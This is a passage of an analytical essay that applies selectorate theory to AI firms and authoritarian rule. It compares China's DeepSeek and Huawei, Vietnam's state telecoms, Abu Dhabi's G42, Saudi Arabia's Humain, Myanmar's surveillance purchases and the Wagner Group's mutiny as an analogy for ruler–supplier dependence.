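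DeepSeek's first outside funding, a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026, is harder to classify. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes the terms to The Information, a technology news site, and Reuters could not verify them. Tencent and other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, with votes and the right to sell at any time.

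As evidence of control, the deal looks much like a golden share. The CIW newsletter's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts the fund's contribution at about 1 billion yuan, and ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) values the company at about 351 billion yuan. The state's stake is therefore roughly 0.3 percent, but it came with rights that Tencent could not buy with ten times as much money.

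The deal left Liang in charge, which is evidence that the party relies on him. CIW puts his control at about 84 percent before the round and says he could set the terms because he did not need the money to survive. A party that could dictate to him would be unlikely to settle for so little.

The state's stake has grown since then. DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), again relaying The Information. State investors supplied about 27 percent of it, or about 28 billion yuan, compared with 2 percent in June. Registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. If DeepSeek needs this much money every few months, Liang may not be able to insist on his June terms for long.

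DeepSeek is also replaceable as a supplier. Rival Chinese companies make GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and CIW reports that one important DeepSeek researcher left to run AI at Xiaomi, another joined ByteDance and a third went to Tencent. Their departures hurt Liang but not the party, which can buy from all four companies. Because staff can change employers within China but are restricted from leaving the country, no private lab can easily keep a lead to itself.

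Chips may be where the party comes to depend on a single firm. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism" for a system in which the state provides electricity, computing centres, trained people and protected markets, and companies compete to use them. The state supports chip makers with procurement rules, tax breaks and official guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from the American company Nvidia. Huawei has the broadest position, since it sells AI chips, cloud services and the software that programmers use in place of Nvidia's. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

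So far Huawei has domestic rivals, including Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Alibaba. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate that all Chinese chip makers together hold 41 percent of the home market for AI chips, so Huawei must hold less. But the policy that frees China from Nvidia also removes the supplier that best limits Huawei's prices. If programmers write most of their software for Huawei's chips and its domestic rivals fall behind, Huawei could move from the bottom of the table above towards the top. Whether Beijing keeps a second chip maker strong may therefore be a better sign of its future dependence than anything it does to chatbot companies.

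### Vietnam

Vietnam is also a single-party state, with the same W and S scores as China. Malesky, Abrami and Zheng argue in *Institutions and Inequality in Single-Party Regimes* (2011) that the matching scores hide a difference in who decides. Vietnam's 160-member Central Committee settled important economic questions, while China's 24-member Politburo settled most of them there. Vietnam's party also had more competition for posts.

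Selectorate theory predicts that a larger ruling coalition should lead to more public spending, and a comparison of Vietnam, which had the larger coalition, with China fits this prediction. From 2001 to 2006, Vietnam sent 5.7 percent of its GDP on average to poorer provinces through equalising transfers, while China sent 1.7 percent. Vietnam also spent more on basic education and fighting poverty. This comparison avoids some problems of the large cross-country tests, because the two countries share an ideology, a type of regime and many policies, such as household registration and special economic zones. But it covers only two countries, and Malesky and colleagues think that Vietnam's coalition was more diverse as well as larger, so size may not explain all of the difference. Power in both parties has also become more concentrated since the period studied.

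The larger coalition would make little difference to what Vietnam's leader must pay a firm. A body of 160 is still tiny beside a party of more than five million, so ordinary supporters are about as replaceable as in China. Ownership makes more difference. Vietnam's largest technology companies include:

- Viettel, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.
- VNPT, which the state owns.
- MobiFone, which the government moved to the Ministry of Public Security in 2025.
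- FPT and Vingroup, which are private, though the state keeps a small stake in FPT.

The leader can dismiss the head of Viettel more easily than she could dismiss a founder. But if the state came to depend on Viettel's AI, it would depend on the army, which has seats on the Central Committee and weapons of its own. In the weighted model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the company would add to the power of an already strong member. Giving MobiFone to the police partly counterbalances the army. It also strengthened the ministry that Tô Lâm, the party's general secretary, had led until 2024, which fits Kaire's account of a leader building up his own allies. But the government may simply have wanted secure telecommunications, and we cannot tell from the transfer alone which motive mattered more.

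Vietnam's private AI firms seem to matter less to its rulers than China's do to Beijing. Nvidia bought VinBrain, a medical AI company backed by Vingroup, in December 2024, and the American chip company Qualcomm bought part of VinAI, Vingroup's AI research company, in April 2025. China, by contrast, blocked the sale of a firm that had already left the country. Vietnam has no leading model to protect, wants foreign investors, and will probably have to import AI or download open models. Its leader may then depend on foreign companies that no domestic rival can replace, but those companies have no say in who rules Vietnam.

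### Is it the coalition or the party?

Another explanation for much of this is that the party's organisation matters more than the size of the coalition. Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that single-party regimes outlast military ones because they can make credible deals to share power. A party has rules and posts that outlive any leader, so its members can expect to share in power for years.

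This nearly reverses the loyalty norm, because supporters in Magaloni's account stay for the future the party gives them. For an AI firm, the two accounts predict the same thing in normal times. If the party decides who leads, a company has no rival leader to offer its support to and remains a rich supplier with little leverage over anyone.

The pay formula implies that a leader must pay a firm ten times as much once it has no rival, but an organised party could put its own people in charge of the firm instead. State Grid, for example, supplies electricity to most of China and would take years to replace, yet the party appoints its chairman and can remove him at will. Selectorate theory can accommodate this if we apply the formula to the chairman instead of the company. However, the party's system of appointments, rather than the ratio of W to S, explains why he is replaceable.

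Ideology is a less convincing explanation on its own. It accounts for the rules on what chatbots may write, and the campaign against Ma came as Xi was promoting "common prosperity" and warning against excessive private wealth. But Xi included Ma in a meeting with business leaders in 2025, once the economy needed investment. A party acting mainly on principle would probably have been slower to forgive him. The reversal fits a leadership that weighs what firms can do for it against the threat they pose.

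Much of what the Chinese state provides, such as cheap power and computing centres, benefits a whole industry. This is too broad to be a favour to one ally and too narrow to be a service for everyone. Gallagher and Hanson's argument about the coalition's preferences helps explain this kind of spending, which the other accounts leave out, because a small leadership that wants national strength would choose it. They also cite Kellee Tsai's work on how the Chinese party brought a new class of private entrepreneurs into its ranks, so the party has some experience of turning rising outsiders into members.

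The party's power to appoint people has a limit, however. It can name a new chairman for a grid or a telecom company because many managers know how to run one, but appointing someone to a researcher's job does not give them the knowledge to train the next model. The travel restrictions apply to staff according to their importance rather than their rank, which suggests that officials see the engineers as harder to replace than the owners.

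## What does the theory predict for monarchies and military juntas?

Kings and generals usually govern with the support of a few people from a small pool. Selectorate theory predicts that these supporters are expensive because each has a good chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition. An AI firm that could do some of their work would therefore save a king or a general more money than it would save a party leader, and the people it replaced would lose more. The calculations below are also inferences from the theory's model.

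### Replacing costly supporters

A party leader who has $1,000 and needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 people spends about $101 on them. A monarch or junta leader with the same budget who needs 10 out of 20 spends about $182. If AI can do the work of five of the ten supporters, and any leader can hire it, the monarch or junta leader saves $53. The party leader saves only about 50 cents, because she already pays close to the minimum.

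A junta leader who drops five supporters saves about $39, less than a monarch would, because the people she drops leave the pool of those with a say in who rules. A prince who loses his ministry is still a prince, so the monarch's pool stays at 20, and each of the five supporters she keeps has a one-in-four chance of a place under her successor. An officer who loses his command usually has no further say in who rules, so the junta's pool shrinks to 15. The five remaining supporters then each have a one-in-three chance, so they cost more to keep.

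| | Party leader | Monarch | Junta leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters and pool before AI | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Supporters and pool after AI | 5 of 1,000 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 15 |
| Total pay before | $101 | $182 | $182 |
| Total pay after | $100 | $129 | $143 |
| Each supporter's pay before | $10.09 | $18.18 | $18.18 |
| Pay after, for those who stay | $20.09 | $25.81 | $28.57 |
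| Expected pay with an even chance of staying | $10.05 | $12.90 | $14.29 |

Supporters may not know who will stay. A party official with an even chance of staying expects to get almost as much as he does now. A prince with the same chance expects to lose nearly 30 percent of his pay, and an officer about 20 percent, so both have a stronger reason than the official to stop the plan.

These sums leave out the firm's fee and any public goods. They also depend on the loyalty norm, which implies that coups become rarer as coalitions get smaller. Marcum and Brown (2016) dispute this in *Overthrowing the “Loyalty Norm”*, arguing that the risk of a coup depends on whether coalition members can coordinate against the leader. Ten people can presumably do that more easily than a thousand. *Coups* (2025), which extends selectorate theory, finds coups most likely when the coalition is near the size that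 gives its members the least, which tends to be small or intermediate. In the example, ten out of 20 is about the worst size for members, who would each earn more in any smaller coalition. Members sure of their places would gain from the cuts, and the others would have a reason to plot.

### Birth and command

Monarchies and military juntas both have small coalitions and small selectorates, so the sizes of these groups don't distinguish them. Teorell and Lindberg (2019), in *Beyond Democracy-Dictatorship Measures*, look instead at how rulers gain and lose office. They identify five bases of power: heredity, the military, a ruling party, direct election and the confidence of a legislature. These are dimensions rather than types of regime, so one ruler can rely on several. In Saudi Arabia, for example, one branch of the royal family for decades commanded the National Guard, an armed force separate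 from the army.

In a monarchy, people must be born into the right family to join the ruling coalition. A council of senior Saudi princes votes on the heir to the throne, and 31 of its 34 members approved Mohammed bin Salman as crown prince in 2017. In the United Arab Emirates, the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates elect the president. An AI founder cannot join these families by getting rich, but a prince can own or chair an AI company.

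Power in a junta depends on command of troops. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in 2022 because enough soldiers followed him. An AI founder commands no troops, but he would have similar power if his software flew the army's drones or carried its orders.

Military regimes usually don't last as long as other autocracies, even though their members have the guns. Magaloni argues that a junta leader without a party has little beyond his word to make his promises credible. She contrasts this with Barbara Geddes's explanation that some generals see their time in government as temporary and care most about keeping the army united.

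*Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* finds that collegial juntas, in which several officers share power, are fragile, while regimes dominated by one officer are not. Collegial juntas are also unusually likely to give way to democracy, but no more likely than others to give way to another dictatorship. Officers who hand over power can often return to their barracks and keep their careers. If AI had taken over their commands, they would have no careers to return to and might fight harder to stay in power.

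Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies. Their only real defence is the threat of a coup. The threat is credible and restrains the ruler in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but it no longer works in an established one, where he has gathered too much power. AI that replaced soldiers could move a regime from contested to established, and the allies would have to act before the change was complete.

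### Abu Dhabi keeps its AI companies in the family

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, dominates the UAE, and the country's leading AI company is G42. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, a cryptocurrency site's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. He is the president's brother. G42's investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which holds a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat.

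Sheikh Tahnoon also became chairman of MGX, the AI investment fund that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic.

The ruling family therefore did not have to buy the loyalty of an outside founder. In the weighted model of Acemoglu and colleagues, bringing in a firm is also less disruptive when an existing member takes it over. When three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 rule together, an outside firm with a power of 2 pushes out the strongest. But if the member with 4 takes over the firm, his power rises to 6 and the same three keep ruling, because any two of them still outweigh the third. He can rule alone only if his power passes 8, the total of the other two.

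A monarch who uses this defence has more to fear from the relative who runs the firm than from the firm itself. A prince who controls the security services and the best AI could seize power himself, as an over-capable chief minister could, and he has a claim to the throne. Nothing reported about Abu Dhabi suggests the brothers are rivals, but a different ruler might still prefer to divide the companies among several relatives.

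### What Abu Dhabi buys from American companies

The UAE's largest AI project relies on foreign suppliers. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that should cost more than $30 billion. It will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster involving G42 and five foreign companies: OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The chips are American, and so is much of their software. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's chips for training AI models, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval.

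The terms of that approval changed in July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the new rule, sets different conditions for different buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence, with no end date.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can do so until 6 April 2027. After that they need a new approval, unless they have "become U.S. companies", which the rule does not define.
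- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do so through their UAE subsidiaries, with no end date.
- Suppliers still need licences to ship to other companies, including state-owned ones, but the US government intends to look favourably on applications that involve MGX.

The deadline therefore applies only to the companies the ruling family controls. If those companies lost their exemption, Abu Dhabi could still buy chips for its ministries and host American companies. It would keep much of the computing power but lose its own AI industry.

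The UAE has already made several concessions in return for this access. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance in 2024, the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the July rule praises the UAE's help in the American war against Iran. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

A sale would hurt the family's business as well as its prestige. G42 offers foreign governments "sovereign AI", computing power that stays under their own legal control, but American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, says in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch". American specialists in export controls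 do not know whether to take the clause seriously. It may be a safeguard against technology reaching China, a bargaining chip, or a first step towards an American government stake like the one in Intel. Such a stake would resemble the golden shares that China's government takes in its own technology companies, except that G42 is a foreign company.

Abu Dhabi has some leverage too. Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if G42 lost its chips, and both have influence in Washington. The UAE's investments in American AI labs give it more leverage. EnterpriseAM cites Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks investing in America's AI industry will make the Gulf more independent over time.

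Under selectorate theory, Nvidia is not in Abu Dhabi's winning coalition because it has no say in who rules. Any prince who took over would need the same chips, so Nvidia could sell to him and has no reason to take sides. The US government might care who wins. A prince Washington had promised chips would have more to offer the rest of the family than one it had refused. This is an inference, and there is no sign that Washington has used chips to influence a Gulf succession.

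Dependence also brings physical and political risks unrelated to the ruler's coalition. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon data centre sites in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of its zones there. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned after President Trump intervened. Trump also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

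### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, is more closely tied to the ruler. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, which he also chairs, owns 51 percent and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest. Humain's managers therefore know that the country's ruler in practice can dismiss them.

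In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks offers two explanations for Aramco's purchase. Saudi Arabia may be coordinating its state bodies to build one industry, with capital from the fund, energy and demand from Aramco, and computing from Humain. Or Humain may be struggling to attract private money, in which case the deal moves risk from one state body to another. If the second explanation is right, Humain depends on the ruler far more than he depends on it.

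Humain needs American permission for its chips as well. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that in 2025 Washington authorised Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 for Qatar, of which up to 200,000 will go to data centres that American companies own. The July rule's exemptions cover only the UAE, so Humain's suppliers still need licences.

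Both Gulf monarchies have thus absorbed their domestic AI companies and come to depend on foreign ones for chips. There is much less evidence that AI has replaced any of the ruler's supporters. Humain runs data centres and cloud services and has built an Arabic-language model. Of the 84 megawatts in its latest deal with Nvidia, 50 are for an unnamed American customer. Renting out computing power might bring in money, as oil does, but it does not replace a prince who commands troops.

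Mohammed bin Salman also reduced his family's power without AI. In June 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince. That November the authorities dismissed Prince Miteb bin Abdullah as head of the National Guard and detained him with dozens of other princes, ministers and businessmen. AI might help a later ruler anticipate resistance, but it would add to methods that already work.

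### Myanmar's foreign suppliers

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, became president in 2026. The regime has bought surveillance technology from at least one Chinese company, Geedge Networks. According to Tibetan Review's *Chinese company developing AI-powered technology to predict potential dissidents* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, Geedge sells a commercial version of the system China uses to censor the internet and has exported its software to Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. The software lets governments monitor mobile networks and spot people trying to get around censorship.

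Geedge is also developing AI that would use people's location and internet activity to predict who might criticise the government. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found this work was still at the research stage, and American chip controls appear to have slowed it. Myanmar's case is therefore evidence that a junta bought surveillance from a foreign firm, but not that it relied on AI.

The regime still uses people for much of this work. In July 2026 it set up a committee to watch online activity around the clock for false news, unsuitable content and political attacks, according to Prachatai (2026), a Thai news site. Digital rights specialists see the committee as a tool against dissenters.

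In selectorate terms, Geedge is a supplier. Its software is mainly used to monitor the public, but the people who could most easily remove a general are other generals. A leader who feared a coup could also use its mobile network monitoring on officers' phones, though officers who knew this would plot in person.

Myanmar's junta depends much more on China's government than on any one Chinese company. Intelligence Online's *Xi turns up the heat on Myanmar* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping wants to stop the junta from finding other protectors, though Min Aung Hlaing has courted Russia. In 2025 an ethnic armed group gave the town of Lashio back to the army after pressure from Beijing. Beijing can offer the junta more than a software company can, and it could probably order a Chinese company to stop its service.

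### The Wagner Group

No AI company is known to have supplied the force that keeps a ruler in office. The closest test case is the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company that fought for several governments. Wagner supplied armed men rather than AI, so any lesson from it has to allow for that difference.

Selectorate theory can treat a hired force as part of a coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote in 2001 that King Leopold of Belgium's winning coalition in the Congo was the Force Publique, the armed body that kept his regime in place. Wagner's role was smaller because the rulers who hired it also had their own armies.

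Officers led by Assimi Goïta took power in Mali in 2020 and tightened their hold with a second coup in 2021. Wagner arrived in December 2021, hoping to trade security for mines. It had made such a bargain in the Central African Republic, where it gained access to much of the state and interests in gold, diamonds and alcohol. In Mali it received a fee instead, which American intelligence estimates cited by Parens in *Russia's Bumpy Road to El Dorado* put at about $10.8 million a month. Parens warns that such figures are very hard to verify. He also cites a British defence institute's judgement that the Mali operation made no profit.

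Mali's rulers took more control of the country's gold. They changed the mining law in 2023, arrested employees of the Canadian company Barrick Gold, and obtained a settlement of about $430 million. They needed Wagner's fighters but refused to hand over the gold that paid for them.

That may have changed as the war worsened. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) relays a report that Russian forces, who now escort fuel convoys through a jihadist blockade of the capital, receive mining concessions and gold-refining deals in return. Parens, however, says Russia has failed to gain access to Mali's gold. If the report is right, the junta conceded more when it had the fewest alternatives, as the theory would predict.

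#### The mutiny

Wagner's most important customer was the Russian state. President Vladimir Putin said the government had paid the company 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. That month Wagner captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut after a long battle. In June the Defence Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have ended the company's independence. Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused.

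On 24 June Wagner's fighters took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several military aircraft and drove towards Moscow. No large army unit joined them. Prigozhin turned back the same day, about 200 kilometres from the capital, under a deal that the president of Belarus had arranged. Two months later he died in a plane crash. Many Western officials suspected the Russian government, which denied involvement.

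Magaloni's model of a dictator and a powerful rival suggests why the money did not keep Prigozhin loyal. Let O be the value of holding office, and f the fraction of that value that the rival already enjoys through his own organisation. Let v be his chance of winning a revolt and r the cost of attempting one. He revolts when

vO − r > fO.

The ruler's payment to him does not appear, because in this model he keeps it whether or not he revolts. The Defence Ministry's order threatened f. If O is 100, v is 0.15 and r is 10, a revolt is worth 5. A commander whose force is worth 10 to him stays loyal, but if he is about to lose it, he revolts despite his poor chances. Letting f change is an addition to Magaloni's model. The model also exaggerates Prigozhin's aims, since he said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the head of the armed forces, not Putin.

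The pay formula gives a similar explanation. The order lowered Wagner's chance of keeping its place under the present ruler, which raised the pay needed to keep it loyal just when the capture of Bakhmut had made Wagner less necessary. As inferred earlier, a ruler who threatens to seize a firm may provoke it to act first.

Wagner could frighten the ruler but not replace him, because it had no challenger to support and the rest of the coalition waited or stayed loyal. It also depended on the Defence Ministry for ammunition, as an AI firm depends on others for chips and power.

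#### What happened to Wagner's customers

The Russian state kept Wagner's business after removing the man who had built it. In much of Africa, it replaced Wagner with Africa Corps, a Defence Ministry force that hired many former Wagner fighters. Africa Corps troops began arriving in Mali in January 2025, and the force officially began operations there in June, two years after the mutiny, according to *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026), an Amnesty International article published by allAfrica. By the earlier calculation, a two-year delay adds little to what a firm can charge.

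A quarrel in Moscow changed who supplied protection to Mali's rulers, who had no part in the decision. A company that they could have played off against the Russian government became part of that government. Rulers who buy AI from abroad face the same danger, because Washington or Beijing could take control of a supplier or tell it whom to serve.

Africa Corps has not made Mali safe. In April 2026 Tuareg separatists and jihadists captured the northern city of Kidal and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Africanews' *Malian army and Russian fighters retake key city of Kidal* (2026) reports that the army and its Russian partners returned there in October, after the separatists withdrew. A week earlier, jihadists said they had ambushed a Russian convoy near Niono, according to allAfrica's *Vers un enlisement de l'Africa Corps ?* (2026), which describes the mission as getting bogged down.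 The junta has survived, but we cannot tell whether it would have fallen without Russian help.

Like Sheikh Tahnoon, Camara was the supplier's main contact and already a leading member of the ruling group. The United States imposed sanctions on Camara in 2023 for helping to bring Wagner into Mali. An officer in this position gains an armed ally that his colleagues lack.

An AI firm could be stronger than Wagner in some ways and weaker in others. The Defence Ministry could hire Wagner's fighters one by one, but a state that seized an AI company might not be able to run its models without the engineers. An AI firm could also disable a system from another country, while Wagner had to send a column of vehicles up a motorway. But an AI firm has no armed men to protect its founder from arrest, and a ruler could replace much of its product with an open model.

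The Sahel offers no real test of the theory's predictions about AI. Mali has bought armed drones from the Turkish company Baykar, but a drone with a human pilot does not replace the officer who gives the orders. Juntas publish few of their contracts, so a lack of reported AI deals is weak evidence that none exist. Russia is a possible supplier, since its largest bank offers AI models to countries in the Global South. But Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) cites an expert who thinks Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones. A junta could download a Chinese model instead, but it would still need computers to run it.

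### How princes and officers might react

The table compares the two kinds of regime. The evidence on price comes from the UAE and Mali, and the other entries are inferences.

| | Monarchy | Junta |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the selectorate | Birth into a ruling family | Command of troops |
| How a firm could enter the coalition | A prince owns or chairs it | An officer runs it, or its systems control weapons |
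| Price of foreign suppliers so far | Investment, a break with Chinese suppliers, and perhaps ownership of the firm | Monthly fees, and reportedly mining rights |
| Ruler's main defence | Putting a relative in charge | Buying from several foreign suppliers |
| Weakness of the defence | The relative may have a claim to the throne | The officer who deals with a supplier gains an ally |
| Options of those whom AI replaces | Wait for the next succession | Act before they lose their troops |

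A prince who loses his job to AI keeps his title and usually an income. He also remains eligible for the next ruler's coalition, and in a hereditary system there will certainly be a succession. A monarch can therefore offer him an allowance and a reasonable hope for his family. But the model also implies that replacing princes is risky for her. A challenger recruits mostly from people outside the ruler's coalition, and replaced princes are the most natural recruits because they already belong to the selectorate and may have supporters of their own.

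An officer has less time because his bargaining power comes from his troops and disappears when software takes over their work. New military systems take months or years to install, and officers would have to help test them, so they would see their replacement coming while they still commanded soldiers. Mali's rulers have already faced discontent in the ranks without any AI. In August 2025 they arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged plot.

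The prediction also depends on how a junta divides power. Where several officers share it, each could veto a plan that might remove him, so the group would probably buy AI to watch the public and leave its own commands alone. A single dominant officer could go further. His safest course would be to automate units far from the capital first, and the troops near his palace only once their officers could no longer stop him. But those officers could foresee this too, and the removal of the first commander might be enough to warn them.
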